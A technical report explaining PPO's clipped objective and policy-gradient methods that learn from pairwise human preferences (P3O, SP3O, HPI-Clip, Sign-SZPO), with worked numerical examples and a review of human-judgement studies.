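# Clipped policy objectives for learning from pairwise human preferences

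## Policy gradients, the PPO clip and learning from comparisons

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later used it to train language models on human judgements. PPO maximises a clipped objective, which stops growing once the program's behaviour has moved a set distance from the behaviour that produced the data.

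The original PPO needs a numerical reward. People often struggle to score an essay or a stretch of driving, and find it easier to pick the better of two. The algorithms P3O (2023), SP3O (August 2026) and HPI-Clip (2026) keep a clipped objective and redesign the rest to learn from such comparisons. They share a small amount of theory with PPO.

### States, actions and rewards

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, and the action might be the torque at each motor. In practice the rule is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Each action results in a *reward*, which is a single number. One full run of states and actions is a *trajectory*, its number of steps is the *horizon*, and the sum of its rewards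 is the *return*. Many authors discount the return, multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the parameters that maximize the expected return, $J(\theta)$.

The standard model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor and a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Actions change the state here, so a poor early action can make everything after it worse. Transitions may also be random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

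A *contextual bandit* is much simpler. The policy sees one context, takes one action, collects one reward, and the episode is over.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that text generation fits either description. If each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, generation is a Markov decision process whose state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Its transitions are deterministic, since adding a token to a text gives exactly one longer text. If the whole answer is a single action, the problem is a contextual bandit. PPO for language models normally uses the token version, but Wu and colleagues chose the bandit for their method, P3O. Two answers to the same prompt differ only in what the policy wrote, whereas two robot trajectories may also differ because of chance or because one started in an easier position.

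### The policy gradient

Nobody can compute $J(\theta)$ exactly in a problem of any size, but sampled trajectories give an estimate of the direction in which it rises. Without discounting, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and the average runs over trajectories from the current policy. The rule it gives is to raise the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it.

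Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives the formula from the probability of a whole trajectory. This is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the transition probability for each move. Its logarithm is a sum in which only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The environment's terms therefore vanish from the derivative, so there is no need to differentiate a simulator or a human reader. Rewards received before step $t$ also drop out, because the action at step $t$ cannot affect them.

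The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the policy, with rewards of 10 and 11. If a small batch happens to contain only the worse answer, the update raises that answer's probability, with a weight of 10. The remedy is a *baseline*, a number $b(s)$ that depends on the state alone and comes off the return before the update. Subtracting it leaves the expected direction unchanged, because

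$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

With a baseline of 10.5, the weights become −0.5 and +0.5, and the worse answer loses probability whenever it turns up.

The usual baseline is the expected return from the state, $V(s)$. What remains after subtracting it is the *advantage*,

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

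where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from there. A positive advantage marks an action as better than the policy's average in that state. PPO estimates $V$ with a learned *value function*, usually a neural network, and combines its predictions with the observed rewards by a method named generalised advantage estimation. The advantages are then only as good as the value function, and Lee points out that an approximate one can bias them.

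In the example with two answers, the advantage of the better one is half the difference between the two rewards. The rewards of 10 and 11 affect it only through their gap of 1, which a comparison might supply without any absolute score.

### Why old data needs probability ratios

The policy gradient is an average over actions from the current policy. After one update, the data still comes from the policy before the update, called the *sampling policy* (authors write it with the subscript "old" or "ref"). Collecting a fresh batch for every small step would be wasteful, but reusing the batch without correction is worse. Schulman and colleagues report that taking repeated steps on the same data is not well justified and often led to destructively large updates.

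The correction is to weight each sample by the *probability ratio*

$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

If the sampling policy chose an action 20 per cent of the time and the policy under training would choose it 30 per cent of the time, the action appears too rarely in the data. Counting each appearance 1.5 times, the ratio of the two probabilities, corrects for this. Most papers write this ratio as $r$, but this report uses $\rho$ to distinguish it from the reward. Averaging $\rho A$ over the old data gives a *surrogate objective*, a stand-in for the policy's true value that needs no new data.

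The surrogate objective is accurate only near the sampling policy. Lee shows that the ratio $\rho$ corrects for how often each action appears but not for how often each state appears, and a policy that acts differently in a Markov decision process will also visit different states. A contextual bandit avoids this error because its prompts do not depend on the policy's earlier answers. In both settings, though, maximising $\rho A$ alone keeps pushing the ratio up for any sample with a positive advantage, since a larger ratio always gives a larger objective.

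PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), dealt with this by maximising the surrogate subject to a limit on the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) between the sampling policy and the new one. This constraint makes each update harder to compute, and Schulman and colleagues wanted an objective that ordinary gradient ascent could maximise.

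### The clipped objective, with numbers

Their answer was to build the limit into the objective itself:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big].$$

The clip function returns $\rho$ when $\rho$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that interval. $\varepsilon$ is called the *clip range*. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the value that did best in the 2017 tests, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

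Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, simplifies the expression inside the average to the equivalent $\min(\rho A,\ A+\varepsilon|A|)$. Each sample contributes $\rho A$, up to a ceiling of $A+\varepsilon|A|$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ceiling is 2.4 for an advantage of +2 and −1.6 for an advantage of −2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
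|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | active |
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | active |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |
| −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | active |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | active |

The gradient is zero when a good action has become more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, or a bad action less than 0.8 times as likely. Past these limits, moving the policy further in the same direction doesn't increase the objective.

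The gradient can be nonzero even when the ratio lies outside the interval. In the first row, training has made a good action less likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates on other samples, and the gradient still pushes its probability back up. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely, and the gradient pushes its probability back down. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient in both cases. With the clipped term alone, the objective in the first row would be constant at 1.6, so its gradient would be zero and this sample would not help correct the mistake. The minimum also keeps the clipped objective from exceeding the unclipped one, which is why Schulman and colleagues describe it as a pessimistic bound.

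In each round of training, the sampling policy collects a batch, the algorithm computes the advantages, and gradient ascent makes several passes over the batch. The algorithm then discards the batch and uses the updated policy to sample the next one. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the first step is an ordinary policy-gradient step and the clip can affect only later steps. The clip therefore has no effect in an implementation that takes a single step per batch.

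The clip removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond the clipping range, but it does not bound the ratio. Liu shows that with a positive advantage and $\varepsilon=0.2$, every ratio from 1.2 upwards maximises the sample's term, so 15 is as good as 1.5. One large step can carry a ratio from 1.15 to 1.4. Because samples share a network, updates on other samples can then push the ratio further, and the flat term has no gradient to pull it back. Lee stresses that the clip does not limit the KL divergence either. Liu lists several things that keep ratios moderate in practice, including the start at 1, the noise in the advantages and any explicit KL penalty, but how far these make training on comparisons stable is a separate question. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes PPO's clip in terms of incentives and treats it as an approximation to TRPO's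 constraint that takes little compute.

The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks, each run three times per setting. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The surrogate with no limit on the update averaged −0.39, pulled down by one task on which it ended far worse than random. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 for $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip scored 0.74. Limiting the update clearly helped, but clipping's lead over the KL penalty was only 0.08, with 21 runs per setting. All of these runs used exact numerical rewards.

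### From comparisons to a reward model to PPO

The usual way to apply PPO to human judgements is to turn the judgements into rewards first. Wu and colleagues describe the pipeline for language models in three stages. Developers begin by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on good examples of the task, which yields the *base model*. This model then writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and people choose the better answer of each pair. From their choices the developers train a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that

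$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\mathrm{logistic}\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the evaluator prefers the first answer. In the last stage PPO trains the policy to earn a high score, less a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the base model.

In that last stage, the clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. The clip compares the policy with the sampling policy, which is updated every round, so many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. The KL penalty compares it with the base model, which stays fixed.

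The pipeline works but is cumbersome, because the reward model is an extra network to train, store and run. Assmus and colleagues add that the reward model is hard to check when no true reward exists for comparison, and that there is a danger of distribution shift, where the policy may start producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They prefer to treat reward models as semi-quantitative tools for evaluation rather than as perfect proxies for the true reward.

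PPO also needs a value function, which has to predict the final score from an incomplete answer. The reward model gives one score for a complete answer, whereas the token-level version of PPO updates the policy token by token. PPO therefore assigns the score to the last token, combines it with a KL penalty at each token, and uses generalised advantage estimation to assign credit to earlier tokens.

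Reward scaling is a subtler problem, and it was the main motive for P3O. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to one prompt therefore leaves every preference probability unchanged, and comparisons can't determine which set of scores is right. PPO, however, uses the scores themselves. An exact value function would absorb the extra 5, but a learned one has to learn it for each prompt, and until it does, every answer to that prompt appears 5 points better than expected. Wu and colleagues conclude that two reward models with identical information about preferences can lead PPO to different results. They also cite earlier findings that PPO's stability is affected by settings including reward normalisation, reward clipping and the initialisation of the value function. They were proposing an alternative to PPO, so they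 had a reason to stress its faults, but the arithmetic of the extra 5 holds regardless.

### Three algorithms, three meanings of "learning from comparisons"

P3O (Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization) treats each answer as one action in a contextual bandit. The policy writes two answers per prompt, and P3O updates it using the difference between their rewards. SP3O, which Assmus and colleagues present as a generalisation of P3O, applies to Markov decision processes with random transitions and compares *segments*, short stretches of a trajectory that need not begin in the same state. HPI-Clip is the clipped version of Hedged Policy Iteration, from *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026). Like SP3O, it works in problems where actions change the state, but it allows preferences that no reward function can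 express, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Of the three methods, only HPI-Clip uses a value function.

These methods all learn from comparisons, but in different senses that are easily confused. For example, 70 per cent of judgements might favour the first of two outputs.

P3O as published uses such judgements only to train a reward model. While the policy trains, the reward model scores both new answers and the algorithm subtracts one score from the other. If the reward model fitted this pair perfectly, the difference would be about 0.85, since the logistic function of 0.85 is 0.70. The SP3O paper classes P3O as reward-model-free, alongside Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that fits a policy directly to preference data. That label suits P3O's formula, which requires only a difference from any source, but Wu and colleagues used a trained reward model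 to score each new answer in both their training loop and their experiments. They removed the value function from the pipeline and kept the reward model.

SP3O removes the reward model. For each pair of segments, it asks the evaluator, or a panel of evaluators, for several separate verdicts and takes the share that favours the first segment. The inverse of the logistic function converts this share into an estimated *return difference*, $D$. If seven verdicts out of ten favour the first segment, $D=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, the same figure a perfect reward model would have given. A reward model can err by generalising wrongly from other pairs, whereas $D$ can err because it depends on a handful of votes about this pair alone. If one of those seven verdicts had gone the other way, $D$ would have been 0.41.

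HPI-Clip takes in a *preference margin*, a number $M(z,z')$ for how strongly outcome $z$ is preferable to outcome $z'$. The only requirement is that swapping the two outcomes flips the sign. The margin can be the preference probability minus one half, so a probability of 70 per cent gives a margin of 0.2. For each state and action, the algorithm averages the margins against a sample of the policy's own behaviour, and uses the average where PPO would use a reward. Margins can come from human comparisons, but in eleven of their thirteen main robot tasks Colaço Carr and colleagues computed them by subtracting known task rewards, and in the other two they wrote the preference rule by hand. In separate tests, they learned the margins from comparisons by training an ensemble of three preference models on 100,000 sampled comparisons for each task and algorithm.

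## What a comparison says about the two things compared

A single verdict shows which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the margin from how much evaluators disagree, since they split over outputs that are close in value and nearly all pick one that is far better.

### From votes to a return difference

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the returns $R$ of two trajectories and add a constant $\kappa$ for the evaluator's expertise:

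$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_0)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa\,[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_0)]\big)}.$$

An evaluator with a large $\kappa$ nearly always picks the better trajectory, even when the gap is small. With $\kappa$ near zero the choice is close to a coin toss. Solving for the gap gives the inverse,

$$R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_0)=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of preferring $\tau_1$.

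Suppose 40 of 50 evaluators prefer A to B. The share is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, and with $\kappa=1$ the estimated return difference is $D=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. An even split gives $D=0$.

The votes alone can't determine $\kappa$, because a vote of forty out of fifty could come from experts judging a small gap or novices judging a large one. Assmus and colleagues set $\kappa$ by hand in their robot simulations. SP3O then rescales the values of $D$ to a standard deviation of 1 at each training step, so only the relative sizes of the differences matter.

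Those relative sizes are least reliable for the clearest pairs. Going from 40 votes for A out of 50 to 41 moves $D$ from 1.39 to 1.52, while going from 48 to 49 moves it from 3.18 to 3.89. At 50 votes $D$ is infinite, because $1-p$ is zero.

Unanimous verdicts need not be rare. With the constants that Assmus and colleagues chose, a difference of one unit per step in average reward between two segments becomes a gap of about 10 after scaling. The probability of preferring the segment with the higher reward is then about 0.99995, and fifty independent verdicts will all agree 99.8 per cent of the time. If the difference is 0.3 units per step, they will still all agree about 9 per cent of the time.

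SP3O's published pseudocode passes the raw share to the inverse, which is infinite for a unanimous pair. Rescaling afterwards can't fix this, so a working implementation has to cap or smooth the share first. A standard statistical fix adds half a vote to each side, which turns a 50–0 vote into 50.5–0.5 and gives $D=4.62$. Adding a whole vote to each side gives 3.93. For unanimous pairs, the size of $D$ therefore depends on the programmer's choice of fix as well as on the number of evaluators.

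With a single verdict, the share is always 0 or 1, so any such fix returns the same magnitude every time, and only the sign varies. In their language-model experiment, Assmus and colleagues set $D$ to +1 or −1. An automatic classifier scored each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and they discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.05. For the remaining pairs, $D$ had the same magnitude however much the scores differed.

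### Three ways to score a segment

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two scores but doesn't specify what the scores measure. For a complete run, the obvious choice is the return. A segment stops partway through a run, and a viewer may care about what happens next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In a second clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet, while the second has received a penalty for touching the wall.

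The usual model prefers the first car. It scores a segment by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

Knox and colleagues proposed *regret* instead, the total amount by which a segment's actions fell short of the best ones available:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

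$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\mathrm{logistic}\big(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

The stars mark values under an optimal policy. A faultless segment has zero regret, every mistake adds to the total, and the evaluator tends to prefer the segment with less. (The SP3O paper prints the preference formula with its sign reversed, which would make the worse segment the favourite.) When transitions are deterministic, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

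$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

SP3O's model also looks beyond the end of the clip, but it uses the policy that the evaluator is watching. A segment of length $L$ gets the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L)+\xi\big],$$

and the preference probability is the logistic function of the difference between two such scores. Here $\pi$ is the sampling policy and $\xi$ is the evaluator's error in guessing how the run will continue. The theory requires only that $\xi$ stay within some bound $\nu$, and allows the worst possible errors inside it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a close relative from Marklund and Van Roy, the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the anticipated value of the last state to the rewards in the segment.

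Two robots on a grid show how the models differ. Each robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting. Both start five steps from the goal. After two moves, robot A is three steps away and robot B is seven steps away.

A and B each have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. A's regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and B's is $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of choices go to A. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates regret with a pair that has these same partial returns and a regret of 4 for the worse segment.

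The prediction from SP3O's model depends on the policy. If the policy would take the robot straight to the goal from either end point, the scores are −5 and −9, and the model again predicts a 98 per cent chance that A is preferred (ignoring the evaluator's error). If the policy would never reach the goal from either end point, both futures are equally bad and the model predicts a tie. That may not match how people judge early in training, when the policy can't yet reach the goal but a viewer can still see which robot got closer.

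If A instead starts nine steps from the goal and advances to seven, while B starts one step away and retreats to three, A still has no regret and B still has a regret of 4. SP3O's model, with a policy that goes straight to the goal from where each one ends, scores A at −9 and B at −5, and so ranks B higher.

| Model | What the evaluator must know | Same start, A ends nearer | A advances from far off, B retreats from close by |
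|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The reward of each step shown | Tie | Tie |
| Regret | The best possible play from every state shown | A, 98% | A, 98% |
| SP3O's model | The rewards shown, and roughly how the watched policy will carry on | A, 98% | B, 98% |

The last column matters for SP3O because its segments can start in different states. Under the regret model, a preference indicates which robot played better, while under SP3O's model it indicates something closer to which robot is better off.

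Assmus and colleagues object to regret because the evaluator may not know the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their model, which assumes that people recognise good play. That will be less true where people lack expertise. SP3O's assumption is weaker, but the evaluator must still extrapolate a whole run from a short clip. The simulated evaluators in the robot tests did not have to do this, because Assmus and colleagues computed the future term from the rewards that followed in the same run. In the language-model test, the classifier scored each sentence by itself, without estimating the text to come, so its judgements were closer to partial return than to SP3O's model.

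The partial return and regret models of preference also differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either $r$ or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if $r$ is above 10. Knox and colleagues show that an evaluator who always prefers the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether $r$ is 9 or 11, so no number of these preferences could show whether to gamble. An evaluator who always prefers lower regret judges the decision rather than its outcome, and so ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action when $r$ is 11 and below it when $r$ is 9.

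Noisy verdicts would also help partial return here, because the size of each majority reflects the size of each reward. With $\kappa=0.1$, the win beats the safe action 75.0 per cent of the time when $r$ is 11 and 71.1 per cent when it is 9. But with a panel of 50, the standard error is about six percentage points, which is too large to distinguish these two rates reliably.

The choice of model often makes no difference for complete runs. Knox and colleagues note that regret reduces to partial return when transitions are deterministic and both segments begin in the same state and run to the end. SP3O's score also reduces to the return, since nothing follows the last action. P3O's pairs of answers to one prompt meet these conditions. All three models score each segment separately, so none can represent the cyclic preferences that HPI-Clip allows.

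### How people judged segments

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. Participants read the rules, drove the van in practice episodes, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

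Each model received the true rewards and was scored by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability it assigned to the observed choices, so lower is better. Guessing 50 per cent every time scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Very roughly, partial return gave the observed choice a typical probability of 54 per cent, and regret 57 per cent. Regret clearly did better, though much of what people chose remained unexplained.

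In a second test, which held the difference in partial return fixed, the values of the start and end states still mattered. Preferences had rank correlations of at least 0.3 with the change in state value. When the researchers used the human data to learn a reward function, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model with small training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences. With larger sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, it did worse than a random policy.

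This is decent evidence against partial return, but it supports SP3O's model only indirectly. The correlation test combined the start and end values into a single number, so it can't show whether people favour a segment for ending in a good state without also marking it down for starting in one. The values came from the optimal policy, whereas SP3O's model uses the policy whose behaviour is shown. The participants had also learned the reward function and practised on the map, which makes judging by regret easier.

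A later study suggests that the best preference model depends partly on how the evaluators were prepared. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to push people towards either the partial-return model or the regret model. In the first experiment, they showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 people its regret, with 42 more as a control group. They didn't tell participants to use the numbers, but both groups that saw them moved significantly towards the corresponding model.

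The second experiment trained people to calculate either partial return or regret, with ten participants in each condition. Both kinds of training worked when people were tested in the game they had trained in. When they were tested in a different game, partial-return training still had an effect, but regret training did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate, and participants' reports of their concentration support this. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

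These results suggest that the instructions to evaluators are part of the SP3O method. Someone asked which robot behaved better could give the opposite answer from someone asked which robot will end with more reward, and only the second question matches the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test SP3O's model, and they left a related model, the bootstrapped return, to future work.

People do at least become less reliable as the gap shrinks, as all three models assume. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of pairs of segments from simulated robot tasks and asked which segment better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. The answers matched the true ranking less often when the difference in return was smaller.

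To save human effort, Assmus and colleagues suggest sending evaluators only selected pairs, and cite earlier work that chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. Mu and colleagues prove that, for reward models with independent and equally large errors, this rule tends to pick pairs of segments with similar returns. This complicates the proposal, because people find those pairs hardest to judge.

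### When the logistic curve is wrong

The *link function* converts a gap into a probability. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) explains where different links come from. In the random utility model, each person values an option at a shared amount plus a private amount, and picks the option with the higher total. The distribution of the private amount determines the link. A Gumbel distribution gives the logistic curve and hence Bradley–Terry, and a normal distribution gives the probit model, whose link is the cumulative normal curve. Some applications use a straight line that stops at 0 and 1 as the link.

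These links imply nearly the same value of $D$ for close pairs but different values for lopsided ones. The table gives these values, with the curves scaled to have the same slope at zero.

| Votes for A out of 50 | Logistic | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| 49 | 3.89 | 3.28 | 1.92 |

If people followed the linear link, the logistic inverse would double the weight of a 49-to-1 pair while leaving a 30-to-20 pair almost unchanged. Rescaling all the values of $D$ would not correct that.

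*Sign-SZPO* avoids the inverse altogether. The algorithm nudges all of a policy's parameters in a random direction $v$, runs the original and the nudged policy, and asks evaluators which runs they prefer. If the nudged policy wins the majority, the parameters move along $v$, and otherwise they move the opposite way. For a small nudge of size $\mu$, the change in the policy's value $J$ is

$$J(\theta+\mu v)-J(\theta)\approx\mu\,\langle\nabla_\theta J(\theta),\,v\rangle,$$

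so the winning direction points uphill, at least partly. Zhang and Ying need the link to be smooth and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and symmetric so that swapping the options swaps the probabilities. They do not need its formula.

A majority vote can choose the wrong policy. Suppose a nudged policy scores 1 point higher than the original in nine runs out of ten and 20 points lower in the tenth. It is worse by 1.1 points on average, yet evaluators who see one pair of runs at a time and always pick the better run will prefer it 90 per cent of the time. A correct link would have accounted for the size of the loss. Zhang and Ying propose having evaluators compare whole batches of runs, whose averages vary less, but they concede that people may be bad at averaging a large batch. One error term in their convergence guarantee also shrinks slowly, as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is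 the number of comparisons per update, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, over 50 random seeds. The simulated evaluators followed either a logistic or a linear link, but every method that needed a link assumed the logistic one. ZPG, from their 2024 paper, uses the same kind of random nudge but estimates the size of the difference through the inverse link. Evolution strategies keep whichever mutated policy wins and assume no link. The table gives the average final return.

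| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the wrong link, ZPG lost 22 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3 and 2 per cent. Zhang and Ying attribute the losses to the mismatch, which probably explains much of ZPG's. But evolution strategies, which use no link, also lost 22 per cent on Hopper, so the linear evaluators may have been harder to learn from in some settings. Even with the wrong link, ZPG far outperformed the three methods below it. Zhang and Ying argue that this is because it still recovers the right sign and gets only the size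 of its steps wrong.

SP3O also depends on the inverse link when it uses a panel's vote share. Its robot experiments could not reveal a mismatch between the assumed link and the evaluators' votes, because the simulated evaluators voted according to the same logistic curve that the algorithm inverted.

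## Comparing two answers to the same prompt

P3O uses the fact that, in a contextual bandit, the ordinary policy gradient equals an average over pairs of answers, with each pair weighted by the difference between its rewards. Wu and colleagues credit a similar gradient to a 2020 paper on learning to rank by Xu and others. In 2023, they combined the pairwise gradient with a clip and a KL penalty to train language models.

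### From one answer to two

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The expected reward is $J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_{y} r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y).$$

Subtracting a baseline leaves this total unchanged, and the usual baseline is the policy's expected reward:

$$\nabla J=\sum_{y_1}\Big[r(y_1)-\sum_{y_2}\pi_\theta(y_2)\,r(y_2)\Big]\nabla\pi_\theta(y_1).$$

PPO would estimate the inner sum with a value function. P3O leaves it as a sum. Since the probabilities of $y_2$ add up to 1, $r(y_1)$ equals $\sum_{y_2}\pi_\theta(y_2)\,r(y_1)$, and both rewards fit under one sum:

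$$\nabla J=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\big[r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big]\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y_1).$$

The expected reward has turned into the reward of a second answer from the same policy.

The data comes from the sampling policy, so each answer needs a probability ratio, $\rho_1$ for $y_1$ and $\rho_2$ for $y_2$. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\rho_1\rho_2\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)\Big].$$

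Only $y_1$ gets an update here, although nothing distinguishes it from $y_2$ except the label. Swapping the labels and averaging the two versions gives what Wu and colleagues call the pairwise policy gradient:

$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\rho_1\rho_2\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big].$$

Each answer's reward is the baseline for the other's. The update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

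This gradient has two ratios, while PPO's surrogate has one per sample. The extra ratio makes the baseline the expected reward of the policy being trained, rather than that of the sampling policy as in PPO. Either baseline gives the right direction on average. But the product of the two ratios can grow quickly, because each answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token in two answers of 100 tokens each has a ratio of 1.01, $\rho_1\rho_2$ is about 7.3. Wu and colleagues give two alternative ways to clip the gradient to discourage large updates.

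### A check with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2. The expected reward is 0.9, so the ordinary advantages are 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1.

The pairwise form averages the reward difference over the second answer:

- A: $0.5(1-1)+0.3(1-0)+0.2(1-2)=0.1$
- B: $0.5(0-1)+0.3(0-0)+0.2(0-2)=-0.9$
- C: $0.5(2-1)+0.3(2-0)+0.2(2-2)=1.1$

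The symmetrised version also matches the ordinary gradient. Suppose the policy's parameters are three logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. The ordinary gradient for each logit is the corresponding answer's probability times its advantage, which gives 0.05, −0.27 and 0.22. The next table adds up the pairs' contributions when all ratios equal 1.

| Pair, in either order | Probability | Reward gap | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
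|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 1 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| B and C | 0.12 | 2 | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| The same answer twice | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.05 | −0.27 | +0.22 |

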